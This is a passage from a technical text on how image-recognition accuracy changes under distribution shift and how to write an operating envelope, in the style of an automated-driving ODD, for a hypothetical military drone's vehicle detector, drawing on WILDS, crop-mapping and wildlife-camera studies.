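The bound is correct, but it rarely gives a usable number. For example, a recogniser might be tested only in desert, with 2 per cent error, and used only in snow, where its true error is 32 per cent. Neural networks are flexible enough that H may well contain two models that agree on every desert image and disagree on every snow image. If it does, ½d is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 102 per cent plus λ. Even with the mixed test set above, the same pair of models makes ½d at least 0.7, so the bound is at least 75 per cent, while the true error is 26 per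 cent.

A finite sample gives only an estimate of d, so the full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which grows with the flexibility of H. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, using a simple linear model and up to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With those figures, the sampling term is about 9, or 900 per cent. They did not claim that their numbers were usable, and they left this term out of their approximation. Their estimate of d still correlated well with the accuracy lost between product types, so it has some value as a warning.

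The remaining obstacle is λ, which cannot be estimated without labels from the new place. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of these labels would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. They treated λ as negligible for reviews, because people praise books and saucepans in many of the same words. Treating it as negligible for the drone would mean assuming that no vehicles have changed hands and that a single model could do well in both places. Whether those assumptions hold is part of what the buyer wants to know.

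Later bounds have mostly kept these problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 of them and found that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound. They then computed four of the bounds on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, under conditions chosen to be favourable. All four exceeded 100 per cent until the researchers used part of the training data to tighten them, after which some became informative. But the best bound that needed no labels for the new images assumes that every kind of new image had some chance of appearing in the old data, and a first snowfall would break that assumption.

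Rosenfeld and Garg take a more practical approach in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023). They train a second model, a critic, to agree with the first on old images and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. They use the extra disagreement as a pessimistic estimate of the extra error. Mishra and Liu refined the method in *ODD* (2025), short for "overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy", and compared it with others on ten image benchmarks and one text benchmark. A common estimate based on confidence scores was off by 7 points on average, but it overstated accuracy in 71 per cent of cases. Their own bound was off by 12 points, but it held, meaning it did not overstate accuracy, in 93 per cent of cases. For models trained to ignore the differences between old and new data, it held in only 73 per cent.

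These bounds are usable because they set λ to zero, so they would not account for the captured trucks. They also depend on finding a good critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a critic that disagrees too little produces a bound that looks tighter but may be false.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, estimate how much the correct answers have changed by matching each new image with similar old ones and comparing their labels. This requires labelled examples from the new place, which a tester could also use to measure the error rate directly. For example, 400 randomly chosen candidates from snow would be enough to estimate the 32 per cent error rate to within about 5 percentage points. Chen and Xia's method is more useful for finding out why a model fails, for instance whether the images or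 the correct answers have changed.

### What the envelope has to add

Since theory cannot fill the gap, an envelope has to state which mixture its figures describe. The drone's envelope in the first section specified recall of at least 80 per cent and precision of at least 85 per cent. With the recall and false-alarm rate used above, that precision holds only where at least 11 per cent of candidate objects are targets. The envelope should include that minimum, as a missile's envelope includes its lowest firing temperature.

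A buyer can avoid specifying the mix of conditions by requiring a minimum recall in each one. If recall is at least 80 per cent in both desert and snow, it is at least 80 per cent in any mixture of them. The missile's limits work this way, but the developer may have to advertise the figure for the worst condition. A minimum recall also does not guarantee precision, which would still depend on how common targets are.

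Target frequency may also depend on conditions. Suppose recall is 95 per cent in desert and 60 per cent in snow, and half of all candidates are in snow. If half the targets are in snow too, overall recall is 77.5 per cent. If nine out of ten targets are in snow, it is 63.5 per cent. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes models for this situation, in which the labels and a few features shift together while the distribution of appearances for each combination of label and features, p(x|y, z), stays the same. If z is the ground cover and that assumption holds, recall and false-alarm rates measured separately for desert and snow also apply in the new place. The envelope should therefore list these rates separately, along with the range of target frequencies in each condition for which the overall figures hold.

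Nobody knows the target frequency in advance, and an opponent can change it by moving vehicles. A rough range is still useful, because a planner who expects one target in every two hundred candidates can tell before take-off that most of the drone's reports will be false.

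## What experiments have found when place, weather or sensor changes

Published experiments give some idea of how much accuracy models lose in new conditions. Most compare a model's score on images like its training set with its score on images from elsewhere. A lower score may mean that the model is unfamiliar with the new place or that the place is harder for any model, as a wood is harder to search for vehicles than a desert, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

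*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets in which conditions change between training and testing, sets out a way to separate the two. Researchers train one model on old conditions only and another on the same number of images, some of them from the new conditions. They then test both models on the same new images:

cost of unfamiliarity = score of the model with mixed training − score of the model trained on old conditions

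Harder images lower both scores, so the difference between them comes mostly from unfamiliarity. The method needs many labelled images from the new place, and for several of the ten datasets the researchers could use only the simpler comparison. They also chose datasets on which the scores of standard models fell a lot and left out others on which the drop was small. The figures therefore show how large a drop can be but are little evidence of how common such drops are.

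### Satellite images from other regions and later years

FMoW-WILDS, one of the ten datasets, consists of satellite images from over 200 countries. A model has to assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use. The *WILDS* researchers trained a standard network on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. They tested it on 11,327 other images from the same years and 22,108 from 2016 to 2018. The test images showed different places from the training images, but every set covered all five regions of the world. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

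| Region | 2002–2013 | 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |

The average hides large differences between regions. Accuracy in Africa fell by more than half, while accuracy in Europe and Asia hardly changed. In the earlier years Africa had the second-highest score of the five regions, so a buyer who saw only those results would have thought it one of the safest places to use the model. The collapse required both the region and the later date, which makes it another case of interacting conditions.

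The lowest regional accuracy was 58.3 per cent on the earlier images and 32.3 per cent on the later ones. Mixed training raised the later figure to 48.6 per cent, so unfamiliarity accounts for about 16 of the 26 points between them. A shortage of training images does not fully explain Africa's low score, since Oceania had even fewer and kept the highest score. *WILDS* suggests that African infrastructure may differ more from that of other regions and may have changed more over the period. Africa also has an unusual mix of land uses, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. Nobody has tested how much each of these contributed. The researchers also tried three training methods meant to make models robust to such changes, but none beat ordinary training in the worst region.

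The same test is still in use. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reports that ordinary training reached 67.1 per cent on average and 47.6 per cent in the worst region. Both figures are 14 or 15 points higher than in 2020, but the gap between them has barely narrowed, from 20.7 points to 19.5. The average alone would show the improvement but not the gap that remains.

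Detecting inputs that differ from the training data is also difficult with vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detection methods built on CLIP, a widely used example. A few labelled examples of each class improved the methods' accuracy, but satellite images and a dataset of wild animal photographs remained difficult.

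Five regions may also be too few. *OT on the Map* (2026) points out that places within one continent differ a good deal, and regroups the same satellite images by country. It keeps only the 25 countries or regions with the most images, to have enough for training, and so excludes the places with the least data. Including them would also be a problem, because a single mistake can decide the worst-location score when a location has only a handful of test images, as *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) warns. An envelope that gives a figure for each country therefore needs to include the number of test images behind each figure.

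### Household objects and wild animals

Objects can also look different from one country to another. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial recognition services and one research model on photographs of 117 kinds of household item, taken in 264 homes across 54 countries. Each family's monthly income was also recorded. An answer counted as correct if human judges thought any of the system's first five guesses matched the label.

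DeVries and colleagues found that six object-recognition systems were about 10 per cent less accurate on household objects from homes with a monthly income below $50 than on those from homes with more than $3,500. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems classified soap in a Nepalese home as food. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to objects that look different from one country to another, and to familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They also found that three popular image collections contained few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

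Some of the gap may come from the labels. The photographers named certain items by their function, so "refrigerator" could mean pots used to keep things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), which relabels the same photographs, gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A model that answers "mat" is marked wrong even though its description is correct. The same ambiguity could arise for the drone with a farm pickup that carries a machine gun, and the drone's envelope would have to specify whether that counts as a military vehicle.

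*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a network's ability to identify the same kinds of animals when little changed except the site. The 57,868 images came from 20 fixed cameras in the American Southwest, triggered by the heat or movement of passing animals. The researchers trained the network on 13,553 images from ten of the sites. It misidentified the animal in about 19 per cent of images taken at those sites on other days, and in about 41 per cent of images from nine new sites in the same region. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so differences in how common each animal was probably do not explain the higher error rate.

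Differences in background explain at most part of the gap. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the box around the animal, error rates fell to 8 per cent at the training sites and 20 per cent at new ones. The cropped pictures still differed in lighting, camera and viewing angle. More images from the same ten sites did not help much. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the training images, 83.0 with half and 83.4 with all of them. The researchers expected that training on far more than ten sites would narrow the gap, although adding sites up to ten had made little difference.

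Models transferred to new sites much better at finding animals than at naming them. Beery and colleagues also trained two detectors to draw a box around any animal, and scored them by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. The scores fell from about 77 at known sites to about 71 at new ones. The cameras take a burst of up to five pictures each time they are triggered. When they used the detector's most confident box from each burst, both detectors scored within one point of their results at the known sites. A drone that films a vehicle for several seconds might also benefit from using multiple pictures, provided they differ enough for at least one to be clear.

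These results support an envelope that covers a wide range of places for recognising an object as a vehicle, and a narrower range for recognising the type of vehicle. But the average score does not show how many of the detectors' reports were false. With the threshold low enough to find 95 per cent of the animals, only 1 per cent of the reports were right.

Detectors can lose more than this when several conditions change at once. The *WILDS* dataset most like the drone's task contains overhead pictures of wheat fields, in which a detector has to draw a box around each head of wheat. A detector trained on European fields scored 49.6 on fields in North America and Australia, compared with 63.3 for one with mixed training. The landscape, wheat variety, planting density and cameras all differed between continents, and the experiment does not show which mattered most.

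### A large pretrained model in other countries and seasons

All these models were small by current standards, and most of their training data came from one task. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a vast unlabelled archive, and adapt it with a modest number of labelled examples. They hope the broad archive will make the adapted model less dependent on where the labelled examples came from.

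Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested that hope on Prithvi-EO-2.0, a model NASA and IBM built for satellite images. It has about 600 million parameters and learned from a worldwide archive. Its developers then adapted it to crop mapping with about 5,000 labelled samples, all from the United States. The adapted model uses three images from different dates to classify each patch of ground as one of 13 types of crop or land cover. The researchers ran it without further training at 37 sites in 12 countries and compared its classifications with official or regional crop maps.

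Accuracy averaged 65 per cent at the 12 American sites and 40 per cent at the nine European ones. It varied more than that within the United States, from 84 per cent at Kearney in Nebraska to below 46 per cent at two sites in Texas, so "United States" would be a poor description of where the model works. The ranking of the regions also depends on the score used. When every class counts equally, regardless of how much ground it covers, the United States ranks first, Europe second and Canada last.

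The maps used for comparison contain errors. The European map is about 80 per cent accurate by its makers' measure, so even a perfect model would not have scored 100 per cent. Kolluru and colleagues also had to convert four sets of crop categories into one, which may have created further disagreements.

They then held the place and year fixed and compared images from the growing season with images from outside it at eight sites. Accuracy averaged 63 per cent in season and 36 per cent out of season, while the average confidence score fell only from 68 to 61 per cent. At Urbana in Illinois, the model labelled 10 per cent of the ground correctly out of season, with an average confidence of 57 per cent. Across the eight sites, wrong answers with a confidence of at least 50 per cent covered between 12 and 51 per cent of the scene.

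Part of this loss comes from information missing from the images and has little to do with unfamiliarity. The model tells crops apart by how they grow over the season, which images of bare fields do not show. Scores for individual crops fell to less than a fifth of their in-season level, while those for open water, buildings and other land cover fell much less. A human analyst might do no better at identifying maize in February, but would probably know that the images did not contain enough information to do so.

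Kolluru and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent loss of accuracy between continents comes from images taken at the wrong point in the local growing season. Their eight pairs show that bad timing can reduce accuracy as much as a change of continent, but not that it explains the whole European result. Both European sites in the comparison had well-timed images, yet scores there were only 56 and 43 per cent, below the American average.

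The experiment does provide limits that a data sheet could include. The images must be taken within the local growing season. Accuracy held up when they were 45 to 90 days apart but dropped by about 11 points when they were less than 30 days apart. A user can check both conditions with a calendar and some knowledge of local farming.

A larger model narrowed the gap. Kolluru and colleagues ran the previous version of Prithvi, which had 100 million parameters, on the same images. The new version did better by 5.5 points in the United States and 10.5 in Europe, which reduced the gap between the two from about 29 points to 24. Many things besides size changed between the versions, so the comparison does not show what caused the improvement. The paper also cites 2026 work on other satellite foundation models. Their general features worked well for American maize and soya but failed in Argentina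 and sub-Saharan Africa, where they did no better than simple measures of colour.

Using coarser categories recovered some accuracy. Kolluru and colleagues merged three pairs of categories that the model often confused, such as forest and wetland. Merging can never lower this kind of accuracy, because it only turns some mistakes into correct answers, but the size of the gain varied by place. Gains averaged 2 points in the United States, 4 in Europe and 19 in Canada, because the model had confused the paired categories more often in the places where it was less capable. Even with the coarser categories, Europe stayed about 22 points behind the United States.

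### Weather and damaged images

Weather is harder to study than place because researchers cannot make it snow on the same vehicles they filmed in the sun. Many therefore add simulated weather to existing pictures. The correct answers stay the same, so any fall in the score must come from the change to the image. The best-known test of this type, ImageNet-C, applies artificial fog, snow, noise and other damage to ordinary photographs. It supplied the heavily pixelated pictures on which the fifty classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues did badly.

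Kolluru and colleagues tested clouds the same way, covering part of the scene at 14 of their sites with artificial cloud or shadow in one or all of the three images. Clouds in one image did limited damage to the results because the other two still showed how the crop had grown. Clouds in all three did more damage at every level of cover. The researchers judged the results reliable with less than 15 per cent of the scene covered, doubtful between 15 and 25 per cent, and unreliable above that.

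This is close to a missile's temperature limit, which is a number on a scale that an instrument can read. It was possible because cloud seen from above either hides the ground or does not, and its extent is easy to measure. Fog partly obscures everything a low-flying drone sees, by an amount that varies with the fog's density, so a limit for it needs a physical scale like the one Levy Birkental and colleagues used.

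Real snow hides roads, changes how vehicles are parked and comes with low sun. A filter that simulates snow by whitening a summer photograph reproduces none of these effects. Results on altered images are therefore good evidence that a model is sensitive to a certain kind of image damage, but weaker evidence of how often it will fail in real winter conditions. They could underestimate the failure rate because the filter omits these effects, or overestimate it because the filter may add artefacts that real snow doesn't produce.

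Many of the wildlife cameras worked at night. In their real images, Beery and colleagues traced the detectors' failures at new sites to poor light, motion blur, small or partly hidden animals, camouflage and animals too close to the lens. These problems also occurred at the known sites, but the detectors handled them better there. A tester who measured the effect of darkness only at known sites would have underestimated it at new ones.

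### A different sensor or viewing angle

The best-known military example is an experimental Air Force program for recognising targets, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior official for intelligence and surveillance, described in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report by Defense One, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its output indicated 90 per cent confidence.

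People have concluded more from Simpson's remark than the evidence supports. He gave no number of images and no exact score for the original conditions, which the report describes only as perfect. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the project can tell which change caused the failure. Accounts of the target also differ. Defense One describes a surface-to-surface missile, while HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes a surface-to-air one. A later Military Times article reports that the program failed in "real conditions", which the original report does not mention. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs.

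Published work still makes the story believable. Shaya's radar networks also failed on vehicle types for which they had no training images from a steep angle. The crop model at Urbana was overconfident by about 47 points, compared with about 65 for Simpson's program. Defense One also quotes a practical reason to expect more such cases. The armed forces may have many images from one viewpoint, such as straight down, and very few from any other, and pictures of an opponent's missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians.

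Another *WILDS* dataset, from medicine, provides a cleaner test of a change in equipment. A model classifies small patches of tissue by whether they contain a tumour, and hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Accuracy averaged 93.2 per cent on slides from the hospitals in the training set and 70.3 per cent on slides from a new one. The researchers could not use mixed training here, so some of the 23-point drop may have occurred because the new hospital's slides were harder to classify. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied widely between training runs.

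A new sensor does not always cause a sudden loss of accuracy. WorldView-3, a commercial imaging satellite, began work in 2014, after the last training images in FMoW-WILDS were taken but before the later test images. *WILDS* looked for a sudden drop when the satellite arrived and found none. Accuracy instead declined gradually over the years, which suggests changes on the ground or in the collection as a whole.

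When part of a sensor fails, the effect depends on how the software replaces the missing data. Kolluru and colleagues removed each of the six colour bands in turn from the crop model's images and replaced it with either zeros or a plausible average value. Zeros did more damage in every case, especially for the near-infrared band and one of the two short-wave infrared bands. Losing the red band did the most harm with either replacement. Requiring all bands to be working would make an operating envelope safe but strict. If the envelope allows for a lost band, it must also specify the replacement value, because that value is all the model receives for the band.

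### When old scores predict new ones

The results so far each concern one model or a few. Testers could save most of the work if they could predict a model's score in snow from its score in the desert. The bounds in the previous section are little help, because they allow almost any score in the new place. Experiments have found a much more regular relationship between scores in the old and new places than the bounds require.

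Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy in old and new conditions and plotted one against the other. In many cases the points lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in old conditions) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than one from 50 to 51. The line accounted for 98.4 per cent of the variation in the new scores for 162 models on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, and 99.0 per cent for 790 models on small photographs with artificial fog. Training a model for longer, giving it more images of the same kind or changing its design usually moved it along the same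 line.

Suppose one version of the drone's recogniser is 80 per cent accurate in desert and 60 per cent in snow, and a second is 90 per cent accurate in desert and 72 per cent in snow. The line through these two points predicts that a third version with 95 per cent accuracy in desert will reach about 80 per cent in snow. Testers need labelled snow images to measure the first two versions, but no new ones to make this prediction for the third. The line for snow cannot be used to predict accuracy in fog or in another country.

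Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why such lines occur. Treat each image as a point in a space with d dimensions, in which targets cluster around μ and non-targets around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. The two kinds are equally common. A linear classifier looks along one direction θ, of length 1, and is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the new conditions multiply the distance between the clusters by α and the spread by γ, and push the clusters by an amount β in a random direction Δ. Then

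Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

The first term affects every classifier in the same way, so on its own it would put them all on one line. The second differs between classifiers, but it is tiny when d is large, because two unrelated directions in many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Images have thousands of dimensions. Real networks are not linear and real images do not form two round clusters, so this illustrates how the pattern can arise but does not prove that it will.

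The same formula shows how an opponent can break the pattern. The second term is small only because Δ does not depend on the classifier. An opponent who knows the classifier can choose Δ to point directly against θ, and two models with equal scores in the desert may then score very differently. A line fitted to results in natural snow therefore cannot be relied on to predict how a model will score on vehicles under camouflage designed to defeat it.

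Miller and colleagues found several exceptions. On the tissue images, models with about 95 per cent accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 95 per cent at the new one. With random noise added to small photographs, the line accounted for only 44 per cent of the variation. That rose to 93 per cent when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs, which is consistent with the simplified model. On a worldwide set of wildlife photographs, networks first trained on a broad collection of everyday pictures followed a different line from those trained only on the wildlife. That initial training made no such difference on satellite images. A line fitted to older models may therefore not hold for a foundation model, and only testing can show whether it does.

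Later work adds cases in which old and new scores move in opposite directions. In the speech experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, the version that did best on familiar recordings did worst on varied ones. Levy Birkental and colleagues gave up accuracy in clear skies to gain it in fog. The second result is less surprising because the training set included fog, and the line relating old scores to new ones describes only models trained on the old conditions. Developers who collect images of snow to improve the drone's performance in snow should therefore expect its scores to depart from the line.

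The speech versions were almost equal on familiar recordings, as were the fifty classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues on ordinary photographs. A trend that is clear between models scoring 60 and 90 per cent can vanish among models with nearly equal scores. Developers are usually comparing nearly equal versions when they choose which to release. If two versions of the recogniser score 91.2 and 91.4 per cent in the desert, that difference is almost no help in predicting which will do better in snow.

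## Writing the envelope as a list of conditions

A system's performance in one place only sometimes predicts its performance in another, so a performance figure needs a written statement of the conditions it applies to. Engineers who work on automated driving have the most practice at writing these statements, which they call operational design domains (ODDs). They write them for vehicles that drive themselves in some conditions and stop or hand over to a person in others.

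### How automated driving writes the list

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. An ODD consists of the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and a requirement that certain traffic or road features be present or absent. J3016 was last revised in April 2021, and ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) has the same technical content.

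The definition leaves open how to write the conditions down. BSI published a British scheme for this, PAS 1883, as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). It contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, first published as ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). In 2025 BSI reissued PAS 1883 as a guide to the ISO standard and removed the parts that ISO had replaced. A developer starting today would therefore work from ISO 34503 and use the guide for its examples. BSI Flex 1904, a taxonomy for future flight systems, is closer to the drone's case. The reseller en-standard.eu lists a second version from March 2025.

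ISO 34503 arranges conditions as a tree with three main branches. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, light and wireless connections. Dynamic elements are whatever moves, including the vehicle itself. Each branch divides further. For example, scenery includes the drivable area, which includes its surface, edges, signs and lanes. A bridge that opens for ships still counts as scenery because its location does not change.

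For each attribute, the developer states which values the ODD includes, which it excludes and which it allows only under certain conditions. ISO requires an objective measure for every attribute, so a vehicle that can cope only with light rain needs an entry such as "less than 2.5 millimetres an hour". A conditional entry might, for example, allow 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

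ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which means the conditions in the place where someone wants to use the vehicle, and from the current operational domain, which means the conditions around the vehicle now. For the drone, the target domain might be a whole province in winter. If the target domain goes beyond the ODD, the operator needs a way to reduce the risk. When a vehicle is about to leave its ODD, ISO expects it to alert a person to take over, stop safely or continue in a less capable mode. The standard does not cover how to test or monitor the attributes.

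Some conditions make poor limits even when they are easy to describe. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), a paper from a British innovation centre, proposes that an ODD should contain only conditions that people can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. By this test, an ODD could include "urban roads in daylight", which people can check in advance with a map and an almanac, but not "motorways on which nobody overtakes", because another driver may overtake at any moment.

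### Conditions the list does not mention

Under ISO's rules, a developer who names a broad attribute accepts everything beneath it, so "rainfall" without a number includes a cloudburst. A developer who names a zone, such as a port, accepts everything inside it that they have not explicitly excluded. Both rules make the developer responsible for whatever is left vague, which is a good reason for a buyer to put them in a contract. But ISO also lets developers leave out attributes that are irrelevant to their system, so if wind is missing, a reader cannot tell from the omission alone whether somebody judged it irrelevant or forgot about it.

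Developers call an ODD restrictive if it excludes everything it does not mention, and permissive if it allows everything it does not mention. A restrictive list is safer when a listed condition takes an unlisted value. For example, if the drone's envelope lists farmland and desert as the permitted terrain, it excludes harbours. But every real scene also has features that nobody listed, such as solar panels, hay bales or fresh road markings, so a strictly restrictive reading would forbid every flight. Any usable envelope is therefore permissive about the conditions its writers never thought of.

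This affects what the figures in an envelope mean. Write c for the listed conditions and u for everything else about a scene. The recall that a tester measures is an average:

recall(c) = Σ p(u | c) · recall(c, u)

where p(u | c) is how often each set of unlisted features occurred among the vehicles in the test images. If none of the test fields had solar panels, such fields carry no weight in the average, and the measured recall guarantees nothing about them. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the place of use, and relies on objective limits and the fallback manoeuvres to deal with the rest. The fallback works only if someone or something notices that the vehicle has left its ODD.

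### From a vehicle to one learned component

A car's ODD usually applies to the whole driving system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nearly the same definition, which Dario and colleagues quote, but applies it to a single "AI/ML constituent". In the drone, that constituent is the vehicle detector, considered separately from the airframe, battery and radio.

Narrowing the subject to the detector changes which conditions belong on the list. The detector's only input is an array of pixels, so rain, height and camera angle affect it only through the picture. Dario and colleagues describe an unsettled question about whether the ODD of such a component should list the circumstances of the flight, such as position and weather, or properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast. A pilot can check the circumstances more easily, but the image properties are closer to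 what causes the errors. Earlier work they cite connects the two for a landing aircraft by starting from limits on the aircraft's position, calculating how the runway would look in the picture, and checking whether the image collection represents those views.

The same translation is simple for the drone's image resolution. For a camera pointing straight down,

ground width of one pixel = height × width of one pixel on the chip ÷ focal length

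A camera with pixels 3 micrometres wide and a focal length of 9 millimetres, pointing straight down from 120 metres, has a resolution of 4 centimetres per pixel, so a car 4.5 metres long spans about 112 pixels. At 300 metres, the car spans 45. If the camera points 30° below the horizon, the distance to the ground along the line of sight is twice the drone's height, so each pixel covers twice the width. A limit of 10 centimetres per pixel therefore lets the drone fly at up to 300 metres with the camera pointing straight down, but only 150 metres with the camera at 30°. Developers can set the limit in centimetres per pixel and convert it to a maximum height for the pilot to follow at each camera angle.

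### An envelope for the drone's vehicle detector

A hypothetical envelope for the whole detector would begin with the entries that apply to every condition:

- Task: mark every car, lorry, bus and armoured vehicle, whoever owns it.
- Model: version 3.2, with frozen parameters and a confidence threshold of 0.6.
- Definitions: version 1.4 of the list of conditions and levels.
- Required performance: recall of at least 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of at most 2 per cent at every permitted level of every condition.
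- Target frequency: precision of at least 85 per cent, provided that at least 13 per cent of candidate objects are vehicles.

The list must include the confidence threshold because changing it would change both error rates. It includes a version number for the definitions because Connected Places Catapult proposes tying every ODD to one version of the language used to write it. Otherwise, someone who later redefines "patchy snow" could change an old limit without noticing. The 13 per cent comes from the formula for precision. With recall at exactly 80 per cent and false alarms at exactly 2 per cent, precision reaches 85 per cent only if at least 12.4 per cent of candidates are vehicles.

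Each of the eight conditions has four levels and a stand-in, something measurable that represents it.

| Condition | Measurable stand-in | Permitted levels | Excluded levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Share of each square kilometre under buildings or trees, from a land-cover map | Under 5%; 5–20%; 20–50% | Over 50% |
| Ground cover | Snow and green vegetation in a satellite image less than three days old | Mostly bare; mostly green; snow on 10–50% of the ground | Snow on over 50% |
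| Visibility | Distance reported by the nearest weather station in the last 30 minutes | Over 10 km; 5–10 km; 2–5 km | Under 2 km |
| Sun height | Angle above the horizon, calculated from date, time and place | Over 45°; 25–45°; 10–25° | Under 10°, including night |
| Viewing angle | Camera's angle below the horizon, from the camera mount | 70–90°; 50–70°; 30–50° | Under 30° |
| Image resolution | Ground width of one pixel, from height, angle and lens | Under 5 cm; 5–10 cm | 10–20 cm; over 20 cm |
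| Sensor | Camera model and software version, reported by the camera | Camera A with software 2.1 | Camera A with other software; another daylight camera; a thermal camera |
| Concealment | Share of the vehicle's outline visible to the camera | Over 90%; 60–90% | 30–60%; under 30% |

The developers permit patchy snow only when the sun is at least 25° above the horizon. The required rates apply to each level of a condition, averaged over the other conditions, so the detector could meet them and still fail when patchy snow coincides with low sun.

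The next table gives the evidence for version 3.2. The testers tested each condition at its hardest permitted level, using 400 vehicles and 2,000 other objects per condition. With samples of this size, measured recall must be at least about 84 per cent to support a claim of at least 80 per cent, and the measured false-alarm rate must be no higher than about 1.4 per cent to support a claim of at most 2 per cent.

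| Condition | Hardest permitted level | Recall (at least 80% required) | False-alarm rate (at most 2% required) | Action outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 20–50% buildings or trees | 85.5% | 1.3% | Route the drone around the area, or have a person search the video |
| Ground cover | Snow on 10–50% | 84.5% | 1.2% | Postpone the flight, or have a person search the video |
| Visibility | 2–5 km | 85.0% | 0.7% | Ignore the detector's reports and return |
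| Sun height | 10–25° | 86.0% | 1.3% | Wait for a higher sun, or send another aircraft |
| Viewing angle | 30–50° | 87.0% | 1.1% | Tilt the camera down |
| Image resolution | 5–10 cm | 88.0% | 0.9% | Descend |
| Sensor | Camera A, software 2.1 | 89.5% | 0.8% | Keep the detector switched off |
| Concealment | 60–90% visible | 84.0% | 1.0%, on empty netting and tarpaulins | Do not treat an empty search as proof that the area is clear |

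Some of the stand-ins are better than others. Sun height is exact and easy to calculate. The share of ground under buildings or trees is a rough substitute for clutter and leaves out hay bales and scrap metal, but a planner can look it up before the flight and mark the permitted squares on a map. Connected Places Catapult recommends such maps for ODDs but warns that they cover only fixed features and go out of date as the roads change. The terrain entry should therefore include the map's date and the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new camp.

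Connected Places Catapult describes a choice between specifying weather by its physical properties and specifying it by its effect. For fog, developers could use droplet size, for example, or visibility, which is how far a person can see. Droplet size relates more directly to what happens in a sensor, but current forecasts do not provide it. Visibility appears in forecasts and historical records and is easy to understand, but two kinds of weather with the same visibility can affect a camera differently. If the testers measured recall at 3 kilometres only in mist, the entry should be limited to mist, and airborne dust would need its own tests.

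The concealment entry fails the predictability test because nobody can know before take-off whether a vehicle will be under a net. The crew cannot act on the limit in flight either, because they may never see a vehicle that falls outside it. The entry is still worth having because it limits what people may conclude from a search. If the drone searches a permitted area and detects nothing, that is fairly good evidence that no exposed vehicle is there, but little evidence about hidden ones.

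### A vague entry and its repair

The developers might have written "fair weather" instead of the entries for visibility and sun height. One example given with the definition of an ODD uses this phrase, for a feature designed to drive in slow motorway traffic. The phrase is harmless in an example, but in the drone's envelope it would leave the pilot and the developers arguing afterwards about whether a hazy evening counted as fair weather.

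To repair the entry, the developers first ask how weather changes the picture. Haze lowers the contrast, a low sun lengthens the shadows, and rain puts drops on the lens. Each effect then needs a number, a place and time of measurement, and an action. The repaired entry might read:

"A weather station within 20 km must report visibility of at least 2 km and no rain or snow during the 30 minutes before take-off. The sun must be at least 10° above the horizon for the whole flight. If rain begins or visibility drops below 2 km, the operator must ignore the detector's reports and return the aircraft."

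A soldier with a radio and an almanac can check all of this. The repair also shows that the table has no entry for rain. A shower can wet the lens even when visibility is well above 2 kilometres, so the envelope needs a ninth condition.

### What model cards and data cards add

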